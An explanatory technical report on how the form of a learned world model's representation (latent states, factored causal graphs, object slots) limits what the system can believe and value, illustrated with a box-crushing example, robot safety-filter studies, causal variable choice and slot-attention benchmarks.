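# How the choice of representation limits what a learned world model can believe and value

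## How a representation can fix what a system believes and values

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents the state of its environment and predicts how that state changes, usually given the system's own actions. A robot with a world model can compare several movements before making any of them, and a game-playing program can search through moves it never plays. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding working models of the physical world in their minds. In today's systems, a neural network learns the model from images, sensor readings and logged actions, without an engineer specifying what each internal variable represents.

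Engineers choose the form of a world model's internal state, which may be a graph of variables, a row of slots for objects, a string of tokens, or a vector that keeps only what helps to predict reward. They choose mostly for efficiency, but the form also determines which differences in the world the system can register, and therefore which beliefs and goals it can hold.

### The parts of a world model

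The notation follows *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026). The environment has a true state s, but the system has access only to observations, such as camera frames. An encoder φ turns those observations into a latent state z, a list of numbers that the rest of the system operates on. The latent dynamics, another learned function, predict the next latent state from z and an action. To plan, the system runs the dynamics forward for many candidate action sequences, scores the predicted latent states against its goal and picks the sequence with the best score. The goal is also a function of z, such as a learned reward predictor, a classifier for dangerous situations, or the distance to the encoding of a picture of the desired outcome.

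The shorthand z = φ(s) combines two steps. Sensors first turn the state into an observation, and the encoder then turns the observation into z. Information can be lost at either step, and the remedy depends on where it was lost.

A world model's representation is meant to compress what the system observes. A colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and most of them have no bearing on where a ball will roll next. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, describes every world model as the choice of a compression target, which fixes what the latent state must retain and, by implication, what it should discard. On this view, preserving more information does not by itself make a latent state better. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a compression is better only if it preserves the distinctions that the intended queries need, so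 someone has to guess those queries in advance.

A world model can predict its latent states accurately even when its representation is poor. Zhu's example is an encoder that maps every history to the same constant. The dynamics model then predicts the next latent state perfectly, because it is always that constant, but the system has learned nothing it could use.

### What "ontology" means here

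In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, but in AI the word has come to mean the set of things, properties and distinctions a model uses to describe the world. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *deconfusing ontology in ai alignment* gives a workable definition for a Bayesian learner, a system that revises probabilities as sense data arrive. The learner builds a model of how the data come about, using latent variables, which are quantities it never observes and has to infer. Its ontology consists of those variables and their relationships to the data and to each other. For example, a learner that watches a long run of coin flips might introduce a latent variable for the coin's bias towards heads, so its ontology would include the coin's bias but not its colour.

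The data do not determine the choice of variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study two Bayesian agents who assign the same probability to every observation but use different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell require only that a latent variable account for any dependence between batches of observations. For two batches of flips of the same coin, the coin's bias does this. So, trivially, does a variable that copies the whole first batch.

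The LessWrong post questions whether a neural network divides neatly into a part that builds an ontology and a part that reasons with it. It suggests that there may be several places to draw the division, or none. That doubt seems fair for networks in general, but a world model with an explicit encoder has such a division by construction, at z, and the argument below requires only that.

The phrase "ontological commitment" is older in AI than learned world models. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) used it for hand-built systems in *What is a Knowledge Representation?* They argued that choosing a representation also means deciding how and what to see in the world. They compared the effect to that of strong glasses, which bring one part of the world into focus and blur the rest. They also noted that commitments build up in layers. The designers of INTERNIST, a medical diagnosis program, first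 chose to represent knowledge as prototypes, then decided that the prototypes would be diseases, arranged by organ system. They then had to decide what counts as a disease, including whether alcoholism does.

From here on, this report uses "ontological commitment" in a slightly narrower sense, to mean a limit on a model's ontology that comes from the form of its representation and that the model did not learn from evidence. In a learned system, the architecture, the size of the latent state and the training objective set these limits, rather than a person drawing up the list of diseases. Often nobody inspects the resulting ontology.

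### The argument

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps each true state of the environment to an abstract one, possibly throwing some information away. Suppose that it throws away whatever separates two states s and s′, so that φ(s) = φ(s′). Every belief, prediction or value that the system goes on to compute is some function f of the latent state, perhaps together with an action a. Equal inputs give equal outputs:

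f(φ(s), a) = f(φ(s′), a), for every f and every a.

If two states s and s′ have the same representation z, any function f of z gives the same output for both. When the right answers for s and s′ differ, the system therefore gets at least one of them wrong. A larger network, a longer search or a better planner doesn't change this, because each is still a function of z. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the system draws from the same distribution in both states and so can't be reliably right in both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, give a one-line proof of this for safety filters, which are programs that check a robot's proposed action and substitute a safe one if necessary.

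*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of how a representation can limit belief. An abstraction merges two states, 2a and 2b, although 2a leads to state 3 and 2b leads to state 4. The abstract model can then predict the next state only as a weighted mixture of 3 and 4, and the abstraction alone does not determine the weights.

Many robots represent values with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the table or the tilt of a cup, and learn what a user wants by fitting the weights. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) considers a robot that carries coffee and has no feature for the laptop on the table. If two paths, one over the laptop and one around it, agree on every feature the robot does have, they earn equal reward under any weights. More demonstrations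 can refine the weights but cannot add the missing feature, so the paper's method adds one when the user complains about the laptop.

### A box that may hold a cat

Suppose a machine disposes of cardboard boxes, 5% of which hold a cat. It earns 1 for crushing an empty box, −10 for crushing a box with a cat inside, and 0 for leaving a box alone.

| Policy | Empty box (95%) | Box with a cat (5%) | Average per box |
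|---|---|---|---|
| Crush every box | 1 | −10 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 |
| Leave every box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crush only the empty ones | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

If the encoder discards information about the cat, boxes with and without a cat have the same latent state, so the system must treat them alike. It can crush every box, which earns 0.45, or none, which earns 0, so it crushes every box. A system whose latent state records the cat can crush only the boxes without one, which earns 0.95.

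The figure of 0.45 is correct, and the machine's predicted earnings would match its actual earnings. The figure also accounts for the cat, since the −10 went into the average at its proper weight. But the learned value cannot represent the objection to crushing this particular box, because nothing in the latent state distinguishes it from the last one.

No penalty can make the machine crush the empty boxes and spare those with cats. At −20, the average for crushing falls to 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05, and the machine leaves every box, including the empty ones. The average also depends on the mix of boxes. If the share with cats rises to 20% and the penalty is −10, crushing earns 0.80 − 2.00 = −1.20 per box, but the learned value stays at 0.45 until enough bad outcomes have pulled it down.

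A robot experiment comes close to this. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, instructed not to spill. One world model received only camera images, and another also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model rated a spill unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch made that mistake once. The researchers then tightened each controller's threshold to hold spills near a target of 12%, and both spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. In trials with an empty bottle, the robot poured 60% of the time with touch and 18% without it. Without touch, the robot had become cautious about all bottles, much as the −20 penalty saves the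 cats by leaving everything uncrushed.

Someone who sees only behaviour can easily misread the beliefs and values behind it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, simulated walkers in a maze with two goals. Some walkers did not realise that they could pass through certain notches in the walls, so when their preferred goal lay behind a notch, they went to the other one. A standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour produced a confident but wrong result, that these walkers preferred the goal they had reached. A method that inferred the walkers' concepts together with their rewards got the preference right, although the walkers had reached the preferred goal in only one of three demonstrations. An observer could make the same mistake about the box crusher, guessing from its behaviour that its designers placed almost no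 value on a cat, when they had set the loss of a cat at ten times the gain from a box.

### What escapes the argument

The conclusion holds for a given z, so it may not hold if z changes, and memory is one way to change z. Zhu's encoder takes in the whole history of observations and actions, and many systems approximate this by updating the latent state at each step. If the machine's camera caught the cat climbing in a minute ago, the two closed boxes can have different latent states even though they look identical now, as long as the encoder retains that earlier observation.

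Adding a second input channel is another way to do this, as the touch sensor showed. Kim and colleagues also ran a test in which the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With colour images alone, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan every time.

Retraining the encoder can also help, but only with information the sensors capture. Kim and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the infrared image from colour images alone. The robot using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but too early and at erratic temperatures. It had learned to lift the pan but not to tell when it should, and by the researchers' measure, the model's encoding of the images contained no more information about overheating than before.

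In the study by Mootz and colleagues, the sensors were adequate but the encoder was at fault. A ball rolls through a small maze containing one randomly placed block, which the camera can see clearly. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, which makes the same push dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The world model's encoder, trained without safety labels, produced a latent state of 192 numbers. A safety filter using that latent state failed to tell apart the two scenes in any pair. It rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. A separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, produced just 20 numbers, yet its filter told apart the scenes in 86% of pairs, so the first encoder's failure was evidently not caused by too small a latent state.

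The first filter met its overall target, letting through about 2% of dangerous actions, but it let through 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. As in the box example, its record looked sound on average despite this failure. When the researchers added the safety labels to the world model's training, the filter still separated only 10% of the pairs, so training a model on a distinction does not guarantee that its encoder will keep it. These results come from one environment and one world model, and a different weighting of the labels might have worked better.

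Retraining can create another problem, which Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis: a goal defined on the old latent state may lose its meaning on the new one. An encoder can, however, drop many distinctions and still support the best possible behaviour for one particular reward. Theorists call this property control sufficiency, and it is closely related to value equivalence. The box machine's encoder would have this property if the reward did not depend on cats.

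### Merging, exclusion and bias

Every commitment so far has merged two different situations, such as the box with the cat and the box without it, into the same latent state. Nothing computed from that state can tell them apart.

An exclusion is a possibility that the structure of the model cannot express, whatever the data. Davis and colleagues mention a common model of electronic circuits in which signals travel instantly along the connections between components. Suppose an engineer fits this model to a thousand measurements in which a signal arrives late because the wire is long. The measurements include the delay, but the fitted model can attribute it only to the components, because its structure cannot represent a slow wire.

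A milder effect is bias, where the model can express a distinction but that distinction is harder to learn, use or read off than others. Suppose two switches, x and y, are each on half the time, independently, and a box holds a cat exactly when one switch is on and the other is off. A latent state that stores x and y loses no information, but neither value alone helps predict whether the box holds a cat. If the state instead stores x and whether x differs from y, the second variable shows directly whether the cat is there, and y can still be recovered. A learner that prefers simple rules will learn to predict the cat sooner with the second code. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, makes the general point that the simplest hypothesis depends on how one represents the data.

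These commitments differ in what it takes to undo them. More examples or a more capable reader can overcome a bias without a change to the encoder. To undo a merging, engineers need the original observations and either a different encoder or a new input. If they kept only the latent states, nobody can recover which of the old boxes held cats. An exclusion survives retraining on any amount of data, because training only adjusts the model within its structure. Someone has to change the structure, and the new model may then need only the old measurements.

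In neural networks, the difference between merging and bias is a matter of degree, because two latent states are rarely exactly equal. In the maze, the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between dangerous scenes from different pairs. A classifier with unlimited precision might still use such a small difference. The classifier that Mootz and colleagues trained did not, though they note that it may not be the best possible one. For practical purposes, a gap that small counts as merging, but that judgment depends partly on how hard anyone has tried to detect the difference.

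All of these differ from an ordinary false belief. Suppose a machine whose latent state does record cats has observed twenty boxes, all empty, and puts the chance of a cat at 1%. That belief is wrong, and the next few hundred boxes will correct it. For the machine that merges the boxes, ten thousand more boxes bring its estimate closer to 0.45, which was right to begin with, and it keeps crushing boxes. Kim and colleagues describe this as the difference between known and unknown unknowns. When an engineer lists temperature among a robot's state variables, the robot can be unsure of the temperature and reduce that uncertainty with each measurement. When a learned latent state omits temperature, the robot cannot represent any uncertainty about it.

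## Factored graphs: choosing the variables and the missing links in advance

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node stands for a variable, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, and the arrows never form a loop. To get the probability of a complete description of a situation, one multiplies a factor for each variable, the probability of its value given the values of its parents:

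P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Engineers use such graphs because they save storage and data. Twenty binary variables have 2²⁰ joint settings, so a table of their probabilities needs 1,048,575 numbers (the last follows because probabilities sum to 1). If no variable has more than three parents, each variable needs at most eight numbers, one for each setting of its parents, so the whole graph needs at most 160.

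A factored Markov decision process applies the same idea to an environment that changes under an agent's actions. The state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends on the action and on only a few of the current values. With 20 binary variables, an unstructured transition table needs about 1.1 trillion numbers for each action. A factored model with three parents per variable again needs 160.

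The designer of a factored graph has to decide which variables to include and which arrows to leave out. These two decisions go wrong in different ways.

### A missing link

Suppose two valves in a plant are each open half the time, and their positions always match. An engineer draws a node for each valve and no arrow between them, so the model computes the joint probability of their positions x and y as P(x, y) = P(x)P(y). The best fit gives each valve a 0.5 probability of being open, so each of the four combinations gets 0.25. The model's probability that the valves agree is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, when it is really 1. With a million more observations, the two fitted numbers would get closer to 0.5, and the model's probability of agreement would stay at 0.5.

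Suppose the plant earns 1 for every hour in which the valves agree. A controller can leave them alone, which in fact earns 1 an hour, or pay 0.2 an hour for a device that forces them to agree, which earns a net 0.8. The model predicts that leaving them alone earns 0.5 an hour, so a planner that relies on the model buys the device, and no amount of further training will change that.

This is an exclusion. The state records both valves, so a system that sees both can tell that they agree, which the box crusher could never do with its cats. But the system cannot expect them to agree, and it learns nothing about one valve from seeing the other open.

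Evidence for the missing arrow does accumulate. Each observation has probability 1/4 under this model and 1/2 under one with the arrow, so after ten observations the model with the arrow assigns the data 1,024 times the probability. But training within the first graph never compares the two models, so someone has to do that separately.

Whether a missing arrow does harm also depends on the choice of variables. We can describe the same plant by the position of valve x and a variable that records whether the valves agree. The valves always agree, so the second variable is constant and therefore independent of the first. A graph with no arrows then gives agreement its true probability of 1.

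### A variable that adds two things together

With a badly chosen variable, all the arrows can be in place and the model can still go wrong. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers do not know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The numbers are invented:

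| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

If a doctor brings a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the chance of heart disease may be 10% or 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol the treatment changed. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. A randomised trial would not resolve the ambiguity, because it would measure only the effect of the diet it used, and its data would not show that another diet with the same target could have the opposite effect.

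Representing only total cholesterol would mislead a planner as well as make it less precise. In the table, 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, compared with 40% of those with a low total and 30% of those with a high one. The planner would therefore steer patients towards a high total and away from a medium one. But the medium group includes both the best available state, high HDL with low LDL, and the worst, so no goal stated in terms of total cholesterol can separate them.

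A poorly chosen variable can also lead a causal search method to wrong conclusions. In the example, HDL also causes another illness, Disease 1, and LDL causes Disease 2. Spirtes and Scheines ask what a standard search method could infer from data on total cholesterol and the three illnesses. These four variables give twelve questions of the form "does changing this affect that?" If the method assumes that every intervention is unambiguous, it gives a definite answer to six. Without that assumption, it answers two and returns "can't tell" for the rest. Two of the four withdrawn answers were wrong. They were that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1 or Disease 2, but raising total cholesterol through HDL would increase the chance of Disease 1 from 20% to 90%.

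In a variant of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with chances of 10%, 30% and 80% for low, medium and high totals. A medium total then gives a 30% chance however the patient reaches it, so total cholesterol is a good variable for predicting heart disease, though still a bad one for Disease 1. Dong (2022) concludes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that a variable's suitability depends on the effect of interest, so it makes little sense to ask whether it can be a cause in general. This is a problem for world models because their designers usually fix the variables before they know all the goals the model will serve.

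### Criteria for choosing variables

Philosophers call this the problem of variable choice. James Woodward, who thinks of causes as things one could intervene on, has proposed several criteria. Intervening on a variable should have a definite effect, and in the first example intervening on total cholesterol does not. It should be possible to set each variable independently of the others, so total cholesterol should not be in the same graph as LDL and HDL, which determine it. Woodward also prefers variables that people can measure and change, and ones whose relations hold across many circumstances. Finally, the graph should be sparse, with a few strong links rather than many weak ones.

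These criteria can conflict. A preference for sparse graphs might lead an engineer to leave out the arrow between the valves. Dong treats the demand for definite effects as necessary, but it is not sufficient. Dong also doubts that anyone will find a rigorous definition of a well-defined intervention or a recipe for picking variables.

A set of variables can also meet the criteria and still leave out something important. The criteria are most useful for comparing candidates that somebody has already thought of. The cholesterol researchers could have applied them all without learning that LDL existed, although conflicting trial results might have made them suspicious.

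### An agent outside its own model

AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, seems to avoid the problem of choosing variables. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer can run it, but in theory its hypotheses include any computable pattern in its observations.

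AIXI does contain one factorization, a split between agent and environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back observations and rewards. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the actions as input, and none has a variable for the procedure that chooses those actions. When AIXI plans ahead, it assumes that it will still be computing the best action at every later step. It cannot believe that an anvil falling on its hardware would damage that computation, because its model has no arrow from the anvil to the agent.

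In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast this with any real agent, which is part of the world it reasons about and is made of parts that can break.

One reply is that AIXI has a substitute for the missing belief, because some of its hypotheses are environments in which, after the anvil falls, the rewards stop or its actions no longer have any effect. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter developed a version of this in 2016. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, and they interpreted the shortfall as its estimate of the chance that it will die. Death then amounts to a reward of zero for ever, so an agent avoids it if all its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative, even if the two sets of rewards differ only by a constant. They also proved that the agent grows more confident of surviving the longer it survives.

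The exclusion is narrower than the anvil story suggests. AIXI can't represent damage to its own way of choosing, but it can represent much of what damage would do to its future observations, which may be enough for some purposes. However, an undamaged agent has had little direct experience that would favour the substitute hypotheses. Its attitude to death also depends on where the designers put the zero on the reward scale, which ordinarily makes no difference.

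Other replies change the structure. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012 that the environment should run the agent's program and be able to alter it, which puts the agent's machinery inside the model. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein showed in 2016 how an idealised agent's hypotheses could include agents as powerful as itself, which AIXI's hypotheses leave out. Their construction needs an oracle, a device that answers questions no computer can.

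### Learning the links

A learned world model need not keep the graph that somebody drew for it. Algorithms that search for a graph using data have existed for decades, so perhaps they will find the missing arrows.

The theory behind these algorithms typically rests on two assumptions, according to Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. The causal Markov assumption is that, given a variable's direct causes, nothing else except its own effects helps to predict it, provided no common cause is hidden. The faithfulness assumption is that the data contain no independencies beyond those the graph implies.

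The earlier box with two switches violates faithfulness, because neither switch alone helps to predict the cat. A search that begins by testing pairs of variables finds no dependence and returns a graph with no arrows, although the two switches together determine the outcome. Defenders of faithfulness can fairly say that this requires a coincidence. If each switch were on 60% of the time instead of 50%, both would show some dependence on the cat and the search would keep the arrows.

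Hidden common causes are harder to dismiss. Spirtes and Scheines note that if two variables have a linear relationship and may share an unrecorded cause, any correlation between them is compatible with any size of effect of one on the other. Kim makes a similar point about world models that learn from passive video, which can predict what usually happens next without learning what would happen after a different action. To learn that, they need recorded actions, interventions or causal assumptions.

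The causal graph learned by one recent world model ended up with no links. In *HCLSM*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) trained a system with 68 million parameters on 206 recordings of a robot pushing a T-shaped block towards a target. The graph's nodes were slots, vectors meant to hold one object each, and a matrix recorded the strength of the arrow between every pair. Training penalised arrows, to keep the graph sparse, and also penalised loops. Every weight in the matrix fell to zero, which implies that nothing in the scene affects anything else, even though the recordings show a robot pushing a block.

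The system still predicted the next latent state with a small error, because a separate network with its own weights handles the interactions between slots. Jaber and Jaber suggest that those weights implicitly represent what influences what, but they have not checked this against the true causes. Anyone who used the explicit graph to find out what the system had learned, or to define a goal, would be misled, however good the predictions were.

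The result is weak evidence about whether a causal graph can be learned. Two of the four training runs crashed, and learning the graph jointly with the dynamics caused numerical errors that the researchers did not solve. With a weaker penalty, the graph might have kept some arrows. The ban on loops, however, is a limitation by design. When a gripper pushes a block, the block pushes back, but a loop-free graph with one node per object can include an arrow for only one of these effects. A graph with separate nodes for each moment could include both.

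*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) describes the difficulty of learning the variables and an explicit graph at the same time, and offers a version without an explicit graph as more robust. That version may well train better, but it has no list of arrows that a person could check for gaps.

### Learning the variables

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that most research on causality starts from variables somebody has supplied. They proposed that machines should instead discover the variables from low-level data such as pixels. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes this task as working back from observations X = g(S) to a small number of causal variables S and the relations between them.

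The theory usually assumes that g, which maps causal variables to observations, is invertible, so that the observations determine the causal variables completely. This assumption is false for a robot that looks at an opaque bottle and cannot see the rice inside, so someone may still have to choose the variables in advance.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) raises the deeper problem that, even if the sensors miss nothing, researchers often don't state which actions count as which interventions. A causal model predicts the results of interventions, which are operations on the model, such as "set total cholesterol to medium". People and robots perform actions, such as prescribing a diet. The model can predict an action's results only if we specify which intervention that action counts as.

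In their version of the cholesterol example, heart disease is a score that rises by 2 for each unit of LDL and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL. A model fitted to total cholesterol alone predicts that each additional unit raises the average score by half a point. An experimenter, who may not know that LDL exists, then performs an action that adds one unit of it, and the score rises by 2. This appears to refute the model, but a defender can reply that the action was not a clean intervention on total cholesterol, since it must have changed something else as well.

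If the defender may always say this, no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule for matching actions to interventions has this problem if it meets four reasonable-looking requirements. An action that produces exactly the results of some intervention should count as that intervention. No action should count as two interventions with different predicted results. Whether an action counts should not depend on which other interventions are under consideration, and an action that creates a new dependence between variables should not count at all. A rule that meets all four is circular because it accepts an action as an intervention only when the model's prediction comes true, so every model that fits the passive data passes every test. To get predictions that could fail, one has to give up at least one requirement, for instance by insisting that each action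 changes only one variable.

Another of their examples is closer to a robot's situation. An agent can stand in any of six positions, of which 1, 2 and 3 are on the left. Positions 1, 3 and 5 pay +1 and the others pay −1. A model that represents only left and right learns from random behaviour that going left pays +1 two times out of three. This is correct for an agent that chooses among the left positions at random. But position 2 is the nearest one on the left, so an agent that takes the shortest route left always lands there and gets −1. Because the model merges the three positions, its prediction holds only while the agent visits them in the same proportions as before. A planner that acts on the model is likely to change those proportions.

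Jørgensen and colleagues show that even if the data and assumptions determine the learned variables up to relabelling and rescaling, the resulting model may mispredict actions outside the training data. Guaranteeing correct predictions requires assumptions about every action the system might ever take. There is also no single correct causal representation for learning to converge on. By their definition, even a representation that is always zero counts as causal, much as a constant encoder predicts its own output perfectly, so a further criterion is needed to select useful representations. For some choices of variables, such as total cholesterol and heart disease, no valid causal graph exists, whichever way the arrow points.

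*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) reaches a compatible view by treating learned variables as measurements of the causal ones, much as a thermometer reading measures temperature. The link between a measurement and its causal variable then has to come from stated hypotheses. Recovering a variable in the usual sense is necessary but not sufficient for substituting the learned version in a causal calculation.

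The same gap can affect values directly. Jørgensen and colleagues mention interventions meant to make a language model more honest. Developers can try to do this by training the model on human feedback, on written principles, or in other ways, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention. "Honesty" might be a variable like total cholesterol, with several components that different methods change in different proportions.

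Learning is still useful, because a system that can revise its variables may escape a bad choice that a fixed graph would make permanent. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Is Worth Representing?* that people revise theirs sensibly. Seventy participants investigated how flasks affect one another, and could observe them at coarse, medium or fine resolution. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. As the tasks went on, participants chose medium resolution more often, rising from 35% to 46% of choices. Those who used it more tended to reach more of their goals, though the correlation was weak.

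The participants chose from three options. In a further experiment, a language model proposed new terms, and a program decided which to keep by sampling goals and measuring how much each term improved the success rate. Roughly, a term's score is its total improvement over those goals, discounted by the estimated probability that the term is valid, minus a penalty for complexity. Dai and colleagues report that the system built more compact sets of terms than the systems they compared it with, and that these sets transferred better to new tasks. Under this scoring rule, a term that helps with none of the sampled goals scores below zero, so the system leaves it out. If the box crusher chose its variables this way and all its sampled goals concerned the speed of crushing, it would have no variable for the cat.

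## Object slots: dividing every scene into a fixed number of things

A factored graph has a node for each variable, but a camera supplies only pixels, so a model needs a way to select which things in the picture become nodes. Object slots, which HCLSM used as its nodes, are a common way for a network to learn this selection. The latent state is a set of K vectors, called slots, each meant to represent one object. The network learns what to put in the slots, but the designer chooses to use slots and usually sets their number.

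### The binding problem

Suppose a latent state has one number for each colour and each kind of fruit, and each number is high when that colour or fruit is in view. A red apple beside a green pear makes "red", "green", "apple" and "pear" high, and so does a green apple beside a red pear. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses this example to introduce the binding problem, which is how a network keeps track of which features belong to which object. Here the latent state is the same for both scenes, so a robot told to throw away green apples must treat them alike.

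With slots, one vector holds "red, apple" and another "green, pear". All slots use the same format, so whatever the system learns about an apple in one slot also applies to an apple in another. Researchers therefore hope that slot models will handle new combinations of familiar objects.

### How slot attention works

Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). A vision network first turns each patch of the image into a feature vector. Slot attention then sorts the patches among the K slots, much like k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.

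The slots start as random draws from one learned distribution. The same equations update every slot, so two that started out identical would stay identical. In each round, the network computes a score for every patch n and slot k, which measures how well they match, and a softmax turns the scores into shares:

share(n, k) = exp(score(n, k)) / Σⱼ exp(score(n, j))

The sum runs over the slots, so each patch's shares add up to 100%. If a patch scores 2, 1 and 0 with three slots, its shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. One slot's share can grow only if the others lose some, which *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes as competition between slots.

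Each slot then takes a weighted mean of the patches, where v(n) is a learned transformation of patch n:

mean(k) = Σₙ share(n, k) v(n) / Σₙ share(n, k)

A small recurrent network combines this mean with the slot's old value to produce the new one, as *MetaSlot* (2025) describes. The slot now resembles the patches that contributed most to it, so it tends to get a larger share of them in the next round. Two or three rounds are often enough.

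Training requires no object labels. A decoder turns each slot into a piece of the picture and a mask showing where the piece goes, and training reduces the difference between the assembled picture and the original. Many newer systems reconstruct the features of a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels.

Slot models fix the number of things in a scene at K. A user can change K after training if the slots start as random draws, and *MetaSlot* is one of several attempts to let the number vary, but most systems use the same K for every scene. Slot models also assign each region to one slot. A patch can be split between two slots, but it can't belong wholly to both or be left out of every slot. The scene can therefore be divided at only one level, because a patch of tyre can't belong wholly to both a wheel and a car.

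These limits are exclusions. A model with four slots cannot represent five things separately, whatever the data. It may still represent different situations differently when two cups share a slot, since a single vector could describe both, but the weighted mean makes this harder. Suppose v(n) were just a patch's position along a shelf, and two cups of equal size shared a slot. Cups at positions 2 and 8 would have a mean of 5, and so would cups at 4 and 6, so the slot would be the same in both cases. Real feature vectors contain hundreds of numbers, so their mean can preserve much more, but whether it preserves enough has to be tested.

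### Which level counts as an object?

Greff and colleagues point out that philosophers, linguists and psychologists have no agreed definition of an object. It is hard to say exactly where even a river or a house ends. They suggest choosing whatever division is useful. A stack of chairs is one thing to someone moving it and several to someone counting the chairs, while someone repairing a chair needs to consider its legs. Some useful divisions don't fit into one hierarchy. A page of text divides into lines or into sentences, but a sentence may start in the middle of one line and end in the middle of the next.

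People can apparently hold only about three to nine objects in working memory, so a small number of slots is not necessarily a defect. But people can divide the same scene differently as the task changes, whereas standard slot attention has no input that specifies the task.

In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) note that the training loss doesn't determine how an object is divided either, because a model can reconstruct a chair from one slot, from separate slots for its back, seat and legs, or from many small surfaces. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested planning in a simulation where the model put a robot arm and its shadow in the same slot. The two move together, so this is a reasonable way to predict video. But a safety rule requiring the arm's slot to stay clear of a person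 might also stop the arm from casting a shadow on them.

An obvious remedy is to have two levels of slots, one for objects and one for parts. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues built such a model, with seven object slots and 28 part slots, and trained a language model to use the slots to answer questions about images. It answered 48.4% correctly, compared with 47.5% for a model with seven ordinary slots and 48.1% for one with 35, so much of the small gain may have come from having more slots. On images in which people had marked the parts of objects, the two-level model located only 2.2% of those parts. It found both the part and its object for fewer than 1% of the parts, though in those cases it almost always assigned the part to the right object.

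### What the slots leave out

In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) measured how much information slots lose. They compared two pretrained vision networks, DINOv1 and DINOv2, which output a "dense" grid with one feature vector per image patch, with four slot models built on those networks. They connected each representation to language models from three families, trained every combination the same way, and tested it on questions about images.

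The dense features won almost every comparison. The gap was widest on RefCOCO, a test in which the model has to locate the object that a phrase describes. With the language model Phi-4, the dense DINOv2 features scored 65.5, while the best slot model, FT-DINO, scored 43.9, lower than even the older DINOv1 features at 46.2. Moving from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 7-billion-parameter one widened the gap, raising the dense score by about 10 points and the FT-DINO score by about 6.

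There were exceptions, such as a test of spatial understanding with the smallest Qwen model, where the slot model GLASS scored 46.7 and the dense features scored 44.3.

Seven slots may simply be too few, so Dey and colleagues also ran FT-DINO with 64 and 144:

| Slots | Spatial test (CV-Bench) | Probe names the object's category |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 55.5 | 49% |
| 64 | 57.3 | 66% |
| 144 | 56.9 | 69% |

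The extra slots made an object's category much easier for a probe to identify, but the language model's answers hardly improved. The dense features scored 59.2 on the same spatial test.

In another experiment, the researchers kept FT-DINO's seven regions but replaced each slot with the plain average of the DINOv2 features in its region. The spatial score rose from 55.5 to 58.5, closing about four-fifths of the gap to the dense features. On a test of whether a named object is in the picture, the same change closed only about a seventh of the gap. These results suggest that FT-DINO loses some information because of how it fills its slots, which better training might fix, and that the averages lose some because seven regions are a coarse summary.

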